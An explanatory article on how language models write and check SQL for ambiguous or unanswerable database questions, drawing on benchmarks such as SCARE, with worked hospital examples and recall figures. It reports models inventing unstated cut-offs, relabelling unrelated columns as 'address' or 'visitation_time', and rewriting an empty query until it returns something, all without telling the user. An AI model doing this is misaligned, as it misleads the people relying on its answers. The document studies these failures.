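# Why language models approve valid SQL for ambiguous or unanswerable database questions

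## When a database question has one answer, several or none

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the language used to query most databases. A SQL query names the tables and columns to read, sets conditions on the rows, and may count or average what remains. The names must match the schema, the list of a database's tables, columns and the links between them. Language models now write SQL well enough that a nurse or a sales manager who knows neither SQL nor the schema can question a database directly. Some of their questions have several possible answers in the database, or none, and models tend to write a query anyway. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 recent models flawed questions with a plain instruction to write SQL, and even the best model detected fewer than half of the flaws.

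One small table is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a hospital keeps a table called `admissions`, with a row for each stay and an empty discharge date for anyone who is still there:

| patient_id | age | admission_location | admitted | discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 82 | Emergency room | 2026-03-02 | 2026-03-09 |
| 102 | 67 | Clinic referral | 2026-05-11 | 2026-05-12 |
| 103 | 71 | Emergency room | 2026-05-20 | |
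| 101 | 82 | Transfer from another hospital | 2026-05-28 | |

A manager asks: "How many different people has the hospital admitted?" This query answers her:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM admissions;
```

It returns 3, because patient 101 accounts for two of the four stays. Next she asks, "How many high-risk patients are in the hospital now?"

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM admissions
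WHERE discharged IS NULL AND age >= 65;
```

The result is 2. But the table holds ages and no definition of high risk, so the cut-off of 65 came from whoever wrote the query. With a cut-off of 80 the result would be 1. Finally she asks for the address of patient 102:

```sql
SELECT admission_location AS address FROM admissions
WHERE patient_id = 102;
```

The query returns "Clinic referral" under the heading "address", but the table has no address column. `AS` only renames a column in the output, and here it puts the heading she expects over different data.

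Both bad queries are plausible. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, uses the same relabelled admission location to illustrate the problem. Its high-risk example is cruder than the one above. The query counts every patient still in intensive care and labels the total `high_risk_patients`.

### Valid SQL and correct SQL

All three queries run without an error. *The Parser Stage*, a chapter in the manual for the database system PostgreSQL, describes the checks made before a query runs. A parser checks the text against the grammar of SQL, and a separate step then looks up the tables, functions and operators the query refers to. Neither step checks the query against the manager's question, because the database never receives it. A query that passes both steps is valid, but it is correct only if it also returns what she asked for. Without the word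 `DISTINCT`, for example, the query about different people is still valid but returns the wrong answer, 4.

Even the check on names can fail in SQLite, a common engine that runs inside other programs instead of on a server. In SQL, double quotes mark a name and single quotes mark text, but SQLite can read a double-quoted name as text when it matches nothing in the database. If there is no address column, `SELECT "address" FROM admissions WHERE patient_id = 102` then returns the word "address" instead of an error. SQLite's documentation calls this behavior a misfeature. The command-line tool has switched it off by default since version 3.41.0 (February 2023), but programs that embed SQLite may still have it on.

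Repairing a query until it runs does not necessarily make it correct. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested a repair loop on 99 answerable questions about a database of cancer biomarkers. Whenever a query failed, the model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters) received the error message and tried again, up to three times. The database errors disappeared, but the number of incorrect results rose. The test covered one fairly old model and a small set of questions, but the mechanism does not depend on the model, because an error message gives information about the query and not about what the user meant.

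### One query, several, or none

Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, a 2024 conference paper by two competing teams of developers, proposed a formal definition of ambiguity for database questions. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, extended it to cover background knowledge. Let q be the question, D the database and K any definitions or policies that come with it. The function f(q, D, K) returns the set of non-equivalent SQL queries that correctly answer q on D, given K. The size of that set settles what kind of question q is:

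- If f(q, D, K) has exactly one member, the question is answerable.
- If it has two or more, the question is ambiguous.
- If it is empty, the question is unanswerable.

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result whatever rows the tables hold. Equivalent queries count as one, so the many ways of writing the same calculation do not make a question ambiguous. Non-equivalent queries can still return the same result on today's rows. For example, the high-risk query returns 2 with a cut-off of either 65 or 70, because the two patients now in the hospital are 71 and 82. The question is already ambiguous, however, because the results would differ if a 67-year-old were admitted.

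K can move a question from one class to another without any change to the question's wording. If K contains a hospital policy that defines high risk as 80 or over, only one query remains and the answer is 1. If K also contains a conflicting definition from another department, the question is ambiguous again, this time because the documentation is inconsistent.

Questions that depend on missing facts are harder to classify. Sullutrone and colleagues treat "List the students in my department" as ambiguous because there is one valid query for each department and the user can say which department is hers. A request to convert numerical grades into letters counts as unanswerable if nobody has supplied the conversion scale. The distinction therefore depends on whether the user can supply the missing fact in conversation or it has to come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues label their "high-risk"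 question ambiguous, but it could belong to either category. If the manager has her own cut-off in mind, the system only needs to ask her for it. If she means official criteria that nobody has loaded into the system, she may not know them herself.

The definition also has a drawback, because it counts a request as ambiguous even when the difference between the possible queries doesn't matter to anyone. Floratou and colleagues give the example of a request for "details of a sale". One query might return the item number, date and price, and another the item name and price. These queries are not equivalent, so the request is ambiguous, yet a user might be equally happy with either.

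No one can compute f, which stands for an ideal judgement that benchmarks approximate. Deciding that a question is unanswerable would require showing that no possible query answers it, and Sullutrone and colleagues accept that a formal proof is infeasible. Instead, they had three large models try to write a query and dropped the question if any attempt passed their checks. An "unanswerable" label in their data therefore means that every attempt failed, which is good evidence but not proof that no query answers the question.

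### Keep, correct, ask or refuse

In the arrangement that Lee and colleagues study, a checker stands between the model that writes the SQL and the database that runs it. The checker, itself a model or a program, receives the question, the schema and a candidate query, meaning a query that a model has already written and nobody has yet accepted. It then has four possible actions, and the hospital table gives a case for each:

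| Question | Candidate query | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| How many different people? | Counts each patient once | Keep the query |
| How many different people? | Counts every stay | Correct it by adding `DISTINCT` |
| How many high-risk patients? | Counts patients aged 65 or over | Ask what "high-risk" means |
| What is the patient's address? | Relabels the admission location | Refuse, and explain that the database holds no addresses |

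Whether to keep or correct a query depends on the query, but whether to ask for clarification or refuse to answer depends only on the question. Lee and colleagues therefore count every candidate query for an ambiguous or unanswerable question as wrong, however well it is written. Changing a value in such a query, for example from 65 to 70, does not correct it.

A checker also needs to choose correctly between asking a question and refusing. The manager can supply a cut-off in her reply, but asking her which address she means would waste her time, because her answer can't add the missing column to the table. A useful refusal names what is missing so that she can rephrase the question or take it to whoever runs the database.

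This scheme leaves out a reasonable response, which is to state the assumption in the answer. A system could reply "two, counting patients aged 65 or over" and let the manager object. The high-risk query is dangerous less because of the cut-off it uses than because the manager isn't told about it. Lin and colleagues give a similar case, a request about the "person with id 5" in a database whose schema does not make clear what "person" refers to. A model may read "person" as "actor" and return a working query without any sign to the user that it made a choice.

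### Counting hits, misses and false flags

A checker that labels questions can miss a problem question, which lowers its recall, or flag a question wrongly, which lowers its precision. Recall is the share of problem questions that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Researchers usually compute both for one label at a time.

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues contains 4,200 questions with candidate queries, in four equal groups of 1,050: answerable with a correct query, answerable with an incorrect one, ambiguous, and unanswerable. Their simplest checker was a single prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to return either a query or a label. For the label "unanswerable" they report a recall of 70.7% and a precision of 84.1%. Those percentages correspond to about 882 flags, of which 742 were right and 140 wrong, and the checker missed the other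 308 unanswerable questions:

- Recall = 742 / 1,050 = 70.7%
- Precision = 742 / 882 = 84.1%

The 140 wrong flags can include ambiguous questions as well as answerable ones, since the label has to fit exactly. (On ambiguous questions the same checker's recall was less than half as high.)

F1 combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 76.8%. F1 is closer to the lower of the two measures than an ordinary average is. A checker that called all 4,200 questions unanswerable would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. The ordinary average of those is 62.5%, which is too high for a useless checker, while F1 is 40%. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a hospital may want to weight recall more heavily, because a needless question takes a clinician some seconds, while an approved query for a question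 without an answer can show her a false number.

### How common problem questions are

Half of the questions in that benchmark are ambiguous or unanswerable because its designers wanted equal groups. For the share in real use, later papers often cite a figure of about 20% from *Know What I don't Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied their own commercial text-to-SQL product, collecting around 3,000 questions about more than 30 tables from education, finance, government and other fields and sorting them by hand. Nearly 20% of the questions were problematic. Of these, 55% were ambiguous and 45% were unanswerable.

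The paper's introduction gives the figure as about 20% of user questions, and Saxer and colleagues repeat it as a share of the questions that users submitted. But the 3,000 questions were ones on which the product had failed, so the description of the data supports only a share of failures. If the product failed on one question in ten, problem questions among those failures would make up 2% of everything users asked. The collection may also have missed vague questions that produced plausible numbers, since nobody would have recorded them as failures. The true share could therefore lie well below 20% or, less probably, above it.

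The figure is also four years old, and it covers some kinds of problem better than others. The largest group, 45% of the problem questions, used a word that fitted several columns, such as "rating" in a table with three kinds of rating. Another 30% asked for a column that did not exist. None of the six categories covers words with no defined boundary, so the study gives no rate for questions like the one about high-risk patients. Its findings about users are probably less dated. About 95% of the problem questions were unintentional, and users could correct 90% of them after seeing an explanation of what was wrong. This is a strong argument for asking users and explaining the problem instead of silently guessing what they meant.

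Floratou and colleagues found a much higher number using a different method. Two people read the 272 questions in KaggleDBQA, an existing text-to-SQL benchmark, and marked those they judged ambiguous under the formal definition. At least one of them marked 112 questions, or 41.1%. But the two readers gave the same label to only about 62% of the questions and disagreed on roughly 103, so both marked only about nine. The share of ambiguous questions is therefore 41% if one reader's mark is enough and about 3% if both readers must agree.

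## How to label a question whose wording is vague

It is hard to judge in one step whether two different queries could both be correct, as the disagreement over KaggleDBQA suggests. Splitting the judgment into smaller checks makes it easier, but some disagreement will remain because the words themselves are vague.

### Four checks in order

The benchmarks define labels and not a procedure, but an order of checks follows from the definitions:

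1. Does the database hold what the question asks for? Match everything the question names to a table, a column or a link between tables, using any supplied definitions. If something has no match, the question is unanswerable and the checking stops. If something has several matches, the question is ambiguous.
2. Does every condition have a boundary? Words such as "enough" and "recent" keep some rows and exclude others without fixing where the line falls. If no definition supplies the line, the question is ambiguous.
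3. Does every reference have an object? "It", "that patient" and "my" point to something outside the sentence. If nothing in the conversation shows what, the question is ambiguous.
4. Is the request complete? The user should have made clear what she wants back, such as a single value, a count or a list, and for whom. If she has not, the question is ambiguous.

The table applies the checks to nine questions and keeps their original labels. The hospital questions are shortened examples from Lee and colleagues. The university questions come from Sullutrone and colleagues, whose sample database has tables for students, teachers, courses and enrolments.

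| Question | Where it fails | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the patient's address? | Database: no address column | Unanswerable |
| What was the patient's diagnosis in other departments? | Database: no column for departments | Unanswerable |
| List the professors for the "database" course | Database: no link between teachers and courses | Unanswerable |
| List the emails of the students on the "database" course | Database: two email columns, personal and institutional | Ambiguous |
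| How many patients received enough doses of divalproex? | Boundary: "enough" | Ambiguous |
| List recent courses | Boundary: "recent" | Ambiguous |
| List the students in my department | Reference: "my" | Ambiguous |
| When did it first happen in the most recent visit? | Reference: "it" | Ambiguous |
| Sodium? | Completeness: no patient, date or operation | Ambiguous |

The database check comes first because a vague phrase can hide a missing column. Lee and colleagues report that a model may label a question ambiguous because it contains the phrase "other departments", even though the database has no column for departments. A system that acted on that label would ask the user which departments she meant instead of refusing.

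A missing link between tables is easier to overlook than a missing column. In the university database, the tables for teachers and courses both have a department column. A model could join them on that column and write a query that runs but returns every teacher in the department as the course's professors.

"List recent courses" is less simple than its label suggests. The sample table of courses has no date column. The only date connected with a course is the day a student enrolled in it, so the question passes the database check only if "recent" can mean recently taken. Someone who wanted newly created courses would be asking for something the database does not hold. Sullutrone and colleagues describe the doubt as one about the length of the period, but there is an earlier doubt about which event the period applies to. (The phrase "most recent visit" causes no such trouble, since a superlative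 picks out the latest date.)

The database check can only be provisional for a fragment such as "Sodium?". The hospital stores sodium results, so at least one complete version of the question has an answer. If it stored none, refusing would be right whatever the user meant.

Some ambiguous questions pass all four checks. In "List the professors and the students in engineering", every word matches something in the schema, but "in engineering" may describe only the students or both groups. The last test for a question that passes is therefore to try to write a second reasonable query that gives a different result.

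A model can turn any of the nine questions into SQL that runs, removing the vague wording in different ways. In the high-risk query, the writer invented a cut-off of 65. The candidate query for "enough doses" in Lee and colleagues' benchmark drops "enough" and counts everyone whose divalproex prescription ended after the start of 2100, whatever the dose. "Sodium?" can produce a degenerate query, which runs but returns nothing informative. It looks up the test named "Sodium" and returns the name "Sodium". A reviewer who scans the SQL for invented numbers would catch the 65 but not the dropped condition.

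### Blurred edges and separate meanings

Linguists and philosophers distinguish vague words from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous word, such as "bat", has several separate meanings, while a vague word has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, where neither measuring him nor analysing the word "tall" will settle whether he is tall.

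Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in what the speaker can do about them. Someone who uses an ambiguous word can say which meaning she had in mind, but if the word is vague, she can settle a borderline case only by stipulating a line, because the ordinary meaning doesn't contain one. When asked a clarifying question, a user probably knows which email address she wants, but she may have had no date in mind when she wrote "recent" and has to choose one on the spot.

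In the opening chapter of *Ambiguity*, Fortuny and Payrató identify generality and sensitivity to context as two further ways in which words leave their interpretation open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates both. "Aunt" has one general meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. "I" keeps the same meaning but refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes. "My department" works like "I", so a linguist would not call it ambiguous.

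The question "Sodium?" is extremely general. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness notes that "vague" has a second sense, abnormally general, and the benchmark term "vague question" uses the word in this sense. A "vague word" is one with borderline cases, which is a problem that has little in common with extreme generality.

The differences show up in the set of possible SQL queries. If the database has two email columns, there are two possible queries, or three if the user might want both addresses. "Recent" gives one query containing a number that can take any value in a range. "Sodium?" leaves even the form of the query open, because the user might want one patient's latest result, an average, a chart over time or a list of patients with abnormal values, and each needs different SQL.

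The cut-off can take any value, but the result changes only when the cut-off crosses a value in the data, so a condition on a column with n different values has at most n + 1 different results. The two patients now in the example hospital are 71 and 82. Both are high-risk if the cut-off is 71 or lower, only the older one is if it is from 72 to 82, and neither is if it is higher. Three possible answers are few enough to show the manager. A table with 10,000 different dates allows 10,001 different lists of recent items, which is too many to choose from.

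*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface built around this difference. If a phrase has a finite number of readings, the user picks one from a multiple-choice list. If it needs a threshold, the user sets it with a slider and chooses whether the threshold itself counts (> or ≥). The interface handles each unclear phrase separately, so five phrases with three readings each require 5 × 3 = 15 options, whereas a list of complete interpretations would require 3⁵ = 243. This approach suits questions that are complete apart from a few unclear phrases. It would help less with "Sodium?", which is not yet a sentence with phrases to mark.

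Some theorists reject a sharp separation between vagueness and ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls lexical vagueness a form of ambiguity, and the philosopher David Lewis described it as hyper-ambiguity, in which "child" would have a separate precise meaning for each possible age limit. Under the formal definition of an ambiguous database question, vague wording is in effect ambiguous too, because each age limit counts as a separate query. The Stanford entry on ambiguity distinguishes the two on the grounds that both meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings of the word, whereas the possible age limits are only acceptable ways of making "child" more precise.

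Lewis's view is a form of supervaluationism, a family of theories on which a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. This suggests a useful test for databases. If every acceptable cut-off gives two high-risk patients, a system can answer "two" without asking the user anything. *AskWise* (2026) applies a related idea by running rival queries to find out whether it needs to ask the user a question. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which cut-offs are acceptable, for example whether 60 and 80 are both reasonable for high risk, and the range of acceptable cut-offs is also vague.

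### The same question under different schemes

Benchmark designers have not agreed on whether to call an ambiguous question unanswerable. An early paper, *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), sorted questions into five classes for the TriageSQL dataset. One class is answerable and four are unanswerable, including "ambiguous". The paper still recommends asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question, so its scheme differs from later ones mainly in name. But a figure for "unanswerable questions" under this scheme includes ambiguous ones, which later benchmarks count separately.

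Zhang and colleagues divided ambiguous questions into those with an unclear column and those with an unclear value. "Name" is an unclear column if the table has separate columns for first and last names, and "good" is an unclear value in a request for good movies. Linguists draw a similar distinction between ambiguity and vagueness, but Zhang and colleagues labeled both kinds ambiguous. They produced some of the unclear values mechanically, for example by changing "15" to "around 15".

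Sullutrone and colleagues sort problem questions into eight categories. Five cover ambiguous questions: unclear sentence structure, a word that fits several columns, a vague word, missing knowledge about the user, and conflicting definitions. Three cover unanswerable questions: missing parts of the schema, missing outside knowledge, and questions unrelated to the database. As the treatment of "my department" shows, the scheme classifies questions more by what a system can do next than by the linguistic source of the problem.

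Saparina and Lapata (2024) use "vagueness" in yet another way. In their benchmark, *AMBROSIA*, a question is vague if it leaves open which set of entities the user means. A question about a banking institution, for example, might concern the bank, the branch or both. A philosopher would call this generality, although cognitive linguists often call it vagueness too, according to the Stanford entry on ambiguity. Saparina and Lapata treat vagueness as a type of ambiguity for simplicity, but acknowledge that many writers separate the two.

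The next table applies the written definitions of three schemes to the same five questions. "None" means that no category fits well.

| Question | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Sullutrone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emails", two columns | Ambiguous | None | Ambiguous: several columns fit |
| "Recent courses" | Ambiguous | Ambiguous: vague word | Ambiguous: vague word |
| "My department" | Needs outside knowledge | Ambiguous: unclear reference | Ambiguous: missing user knowledge |
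| "Sodium?" | None | Ambiguous: vague question | None |
| Address, no column | Needs outside knowledge | Unanswerable: missing column | Unanswerable: missing schema element |

Gaps in a dataset's categories limit what its scores measure. Lee and colleagues have no category for a word that fits two columns, though such questions were the largest group of problem questions that Wang and colleagues collected from a commercial product. A checker's recall on Lee and colleagues' ambiguous questions therefore gives little information about the email case. For the same reason, a "vagueness" score on AMBROSIA does not measure how a checker handles words like "recent".

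Hu and colleagues avoid part of the confusion by giving each unclear phrase two labels. One records the source in language, which is either the meaning of a word or the structure of the sentence. The other records what varies in the database, which can be a column, a table, a value or a calculation. A phrase can be ambiguous in language but clear in the database, or the reverse. "New York" may mean the city or the state, but it is unambiguous if the database has only a city column. "Email" is a clear word that becomes ambiguous when the schema has two columns for it. Whether a question is ambiguous therefore depends on both the wording and the schema, and a checker with access to only one of them will sometimes get the label wrong.

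### Should a system choose a sensible default?

A critic could object that these schemes label too many questions as problems. People often use vague words and expect the listener to work out what they mean. If someone asked a colleague for recent courses, the colleague would give them this term's list without asking for a start date. Commercial software has done something similar for years. *Snowy* (2021) reports that Ask Data, a tool from the data-visualization company Tableau, handles words like "cheap" and "high" by inferring a range from the statistics of the data.

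Asking also takes up the user's time. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 how many questions to ask a simulated user before writing its SQL. With a target of two questions, 64.9% of its results were correct, and with a target of ten, 88.9% were. But about half of the questions asked with a target of ten were wasted. On average, 2.9 per task were about points that weren't critical, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. A real user, unlike the simulated one, might have lost patience and stopped replying.

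In *Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces*, Hearst, Tory and Setlur (2019) tested which default response people prefer when a question is vague. They showed 274 online participants a bar chart of grocery spending with a question about which expenses were high or highest, and asked each person to choose the best response from four charts. Most (56%) chose the chart that kept every bar and highlighted the top several. Another 24% wanted every bar kept but only the top one highlighted, and 20% wanted the other bars removed.

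This supports defaults that sort rows, whereas text-to-SQL models usually write defaults that filter them. A condition such as `WHERE amount > 100` removes rows, which most participants did not want. `ORDER BY amount DESC` keeps every row and puts the highest amounts first, so the user can decide which ones count as high. The researchers also argue against fixed rules such as "show the top five", because earlier experiments had found that what people consider tall depends on how the values are spread. The study covered one adjective and static bar charts, and the researchers left "recent" for future work.

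A default that the user can see is often enough, then, and three kinds of case suit it well:

- The answer is a list. A system can sort courses by date, show the dates and state the period it chose, and the user will notice if the period is wrong.
- One table can cover every reading. A system can return both email columns with clear headings. Hu and colleagues count such an answer as correct and record no effort for the user.
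- Every reasonable cut-off gives the same result.

Counts are harder because "two high-risk patients" does not show who fell just below the cutoff, and someone may copy the number into a report without the note about age. A stated default can also mislead when an official definition exists elsewhere, since a nurse who reads "patients aged 65 or over" may take it for the hospital's own rule. "My department" and "it" usually have no favored reading to use as a default. With 20 departments of equal size, a guess at the user's department would be right one time in 20.

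The right label for a question can depend on context. If a doctor types "Sodium?" with one patient's record open, the latest result with its date is an excellent default. If the doctor types the same word into an empty search box, the system has no basis for choosing an answer.

Subjective words such as "best" and "safe" cause a further difficulty, because a system has to choose a column as well as a cut-off. The system Setlur describes in *Sentifiers* (2020) makes both choices automatically and shows them as interactive text that the user can correct. "High risk" presents the same difficulty, because age is only one of the factors it could depend on.

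An agent can get a correct result by silently guessing what an ambiguous question means. When Li and colleagues let their agent decide how much to ask, 74.3% of its results were correct, but it raised only 2.6 of the 3.6 known ambiguities in an average task. Some of the correct results therefore depended on guesses that happened to match what the simulated user wanted, and those guesses would fail for a user who meant something else.

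Benchmark designers deal with defaults in opposite ways. In one prompt, Lee and colleagues tell the model to assume only what the input explicitly states, which rules out even a sensible default. Sullutrone and colleagues try to remove readings that are too obvious. They ask several models to write SQL without the clarifying information and drop any reading that most of the models produce. This answers part of the objection, since a question with one dominant reading hardly needs clarifying. But the models may agree on an assumption that users don't share, so the filter could discard exactly the cases in which every model makes the same wrong guess.

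### What definitions change, and what happens when they conflict

A definition can provide a missing boundary, such as a hospital policy on which patients count as "high risk", or a missing rule, such as the scale for letter grades. It cannot provide missing records, so if the database does not store patients' addresses, defining "address" will not make a question about them answerable.

Some definitions apply to every question. Hu and colleagues give models general conventions, such as how to round and whether to return ties, because otherwise almost every question would count as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues likewise supply guidelines with assumptions their annotators made when writing the SQL. An answerable question therefore usually leaves some points open, but someone has settled them in advance and written them down.

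Two definitions can also contradict each other. Sullutrone and colleagues imagine a database whose documentation defines a student's performance as her average grade in one place and as her average weighted by course credits in another. Suppose two students each took one 6-credit course and one 12-credit course:

| Student | 6-credit grade | 12-credit grade | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
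| Anna | 30 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| Ben | 25 | 28 | 26.5 | 27 |

Anna performs better under the plain definition and Ben under the weighted one. A model that finds only one definition will write a query that looks correct and will have no evidence that the question is ambiguous, so a checker needs to search for all the relevant definitions before it accepts one.

The newest definition is not always the right one. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a system that asks users multiple-choice questions, replaces an older clarification when a new one conflicts with it. That works when one person has changed her mind, but when two departments disagree, the later document does not necessarily have more authority, and the user may not know which one applies to her.

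Even so, she faces an easier question with two conflicting definitions than with none. "Do you want the plain average or the one weighted by credits?" has two possible answers, while "What do you mean by performance?" could have any number.

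## Judging a question when a query has already been written

A checker receives the candidate query along with the question, so a neat query can make a vague question seem clear. SCARE, the benchmark of hospital questions by Lee and colleagues, includes examples that show how checkers in this position miss vague wording.

The questions concern three public collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, in versions with 5 to 10 tables each. Each collection accounts for 1,400 of the 4,200 questions, 350 in each of the benchmark's four groups. The researchers took the answerable questions for MIMIC-III from an existing dataset. For the other two collections, they filled templates with values from the databases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the results.

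GPT-4o also wrote most of the problem questions. For the vague-word category, the researchers told it to insert a term such as "common" or "more than usual" into an answerable question. For the unclear-reference category, it inserted a word such as "this" or "them". The vague questions are bare keywords such as "Weight?". Three computer science graduate students then judged each question separately, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three agreed that it fitted its category. Doubtful labels like those that divided the readers of KaggleDBQA are therefore unlikely to explain low scores, although the students only had to confirm a proposed label, which is easier than choosing one. No clinician typed these questions, and clinicians' real questions may be vague in other ways.

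The candidate queries come from seven text-to-SQL systems, whose accuracy on the MIMIC-IV questions ranged from 24.0% (CodeS-15B) to 72.4% (OpenAI's o4-mini). Every problem question also has a candidate query, so the checker can't infer whether a question is answerable from the presence of a query, only from its contents.

### How a plausible query wins approval

Models typically miss the ambiguity in questions like "Find patients with sufficient data." The schema doesn't define how much data is sufficient, but Lee and colleagues found that models often approve the candidate query because its SQL looks valid.

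Reading the SQL closely may not reveal that a query has left out part of the question. In the divalproex example, the query's conditions on the drug and the date both come from the question, so a checker that traces each condition back to the question will find no fault. To notice that the query omits "enough", the checker has to go through the question word by word and look for each word's counterpart in the query.

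Models may drop vague words less often than they invent boundaries for them. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failures on their own flawed questions. In 72.6% of the failures, the model had added an unsupported interpretation or value, and in fewer than 1% it had dropped a complete requirement. However, their questions contain several kinds of flaw besides vague words, and dropping "enough" might not count as dropping a complete requirement.

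With "Sodium?", models approved the degenerate query that returns only the name of the test:

```sql
SELECT label FROM d_labitems WHERE label = 'Sodium';
```

The query contains no patient or measurement, but it appears to have everything a checker might look for, including a relevant table (`d_labitems` lists the laboratory tests), the user's only word and a non-empty result.

Sometimes the checker writes the degenerate query itself. When the question was "Albumin?", the candidate query returned an empty result. The model treated this as a bug and changed the query until it returned a result, which was the label "albumin", without working out what the user wanted to know. Saxer and colleagues' repair loop failed in a similar way.

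Models approve queries for unanswerable questions because the queries relabel other data, as with the patient's address. One question asks whether a patient had a family visit during her first stay in intensive care. The database does not record family visits, but the candidate query selects the time of a charted event and renames it `visitation_time`.

A list of forbidden words would not solve the problem, because a question can contain a vague word and still be answerable. Lee and colleagues give the example "What are the five commonly ordered medications for patients aged 60 or above?" Although "commonly" is vague, the question asks for five medications, so a SQL query can rank them by how often they were ordered and return the top five. Without the number, the query would need a cut-off for what counts as common.

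### What the single-pass checker caught

The benchmark's simplest checker makes a single pass. Its prompt contains the question, the schema, the SQL guidelines, the candidate query and the result of running it. The prompt also defines all three kinds of ambiguity and gives an example of each. The example for vague words is the benchmark's question about high-risk patients, almost word for word.

Even with this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only 332 of the 1,050 ambiguous questions correctly, a recall of 31.6%. Its recall varied widely by kind of question:

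| Kind of question | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Patients who meet the "high-risk" criteria | 29.1% |
| Vague question | "BP?" | 32.6% |
| Unclear reference | "When was the first time it happened?" | 33.1% |
| Missing column, new and harder questions | A plausible field that the schema lacks | 53.6% |
| Missing column, from an older dataset | A field that the schema lacks | 60.3% |
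| Beyond SQL | Grouping patients by patterns of medication | 74.1% |
| Small talk | "Did you grab coffee?" | 98.0% |

The checker did best on questions that match nothing in the database, such as one about coffee, because no query for them looks convincing. Queries for "BP?" and "high-risk patients" can look convincing because they draw on real tables with relevant rows.

The same checker preserved 97.9% of the correct queries (1,028 of 1,050), but a checker that approved everything would preserve 100%. When an answerable question came with an incorrect query, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a query in 97.6% of cases and a correct query in 49.6%. It therefore returned a wrong query in 48% of these cases, even though the question was clear. It did worst on errors that required restructuring the whole query, correcting 28.0% of them. Part of the low recall on ambiguous questions may therefore come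 from a general tendency to accept SQL, which Lee and colleagues suspect results from how developers train the models.

### Why a second look added so little

An obvious remedy is to have the model check its own decision. Lee and colleagues tried this in two forms. In the verification loop, a second prompt asks the model whether the output is right, and an objection triggers another attempt. In the self-review loop, the model writes feedback on its output and then uses that feedback to decide again. These are the resulting recalls on ambiguous questions:

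| Model | Single pass | With verification | With self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.6% | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.2% | 15.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 18.6% | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 31.2% | 40.7% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, verification caught 8 more ambiguous questions and self-review 13, while more than 700 still had the wrong label.

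A likely reason is the design of the loops. The reviewer is the same model, given the same question, schema, candidate and definitions as before. If it read "sufficient data" as harmless the first time, nothing new in its input would lead it to read the phrase differently. The reviewing prompt also directs attention to the SQL, because the feedback must begin by stating whether "the predicted SQL" is correct. The loop ends once the reviewer approves.

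Research on other tasks has found similar results. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the judge had written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from an outside source. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Models made some of the missing corrections when prompted to continue with "But" or "However", so they already had the ability to make them.

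Those results apply only partly to SCARE, where the candidate SQL usually comes from a model other than the checker. The checker then has to reconsider its own judgment that the SQL was acceptable, rather than SQL it wrote itself.

The large gains for Llama and Qwen probably reflect the unusually high number of errors in their first passes. Both returned a query for more than 90% of the answerable questions that already had a correct one, but Llama left only 60.4% of those correct queries intact and Qwen only 51.0%. With verification, the figures rose to 97.1% and 97.8%. Verification evidently fixed errors that the model could detect on rereading its output, probably including some missed ambiguities. The stronger models made fewer errors and therefore had less to gain.

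### Judging the question before the query

In the two-stage checker, a classifier first sees only the question and the schema, and labels the question answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable. A second prompt, used only for questions labeled answerable, asks the model to keep or correct the candidate SQL. This prompt doesn't let the model refuse, so a vague question that passes the classifier always gets a query.

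| Model | Ambiguity recall, single pass | Ambiguity recall, two-stage | Correct queries preserved, single pass | Correct queries preserved, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.6% | 36.4% | 97.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 73.7% | 95.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.2% | 35.6% | 98.8% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 18.6% | 47.6% | 60.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 51.4% | 51.0% | 73.6% |

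Recall rose by 22 to 29 points for four of the five models, but by only 4.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Lee and colleagues use for their main results.

The exception is smaller than it appears, because recall counts an ambiguous question as missed even if the checker stops it under the wrong label. How often that happened can be worked out from the published percentages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with two stages:

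1. The checker gave about 1,678 questions the label "unanswerable", of which 701 were wrong, and 527 the label "ambiguous", of which 145 were wrong. That makes 846 wrong labels.
2. It put one of these labels on about 430 answerable questions. The other 416 wrong labels must be confusions between "ambiguous" and "unanswerable".
3. It missed only 73 unanswerable questions in all, so at most 73 of the 416 were unanswerable questions labelled ambiguous.
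4. At least 343 were therefore ambiguous questions labelled unanswerable.

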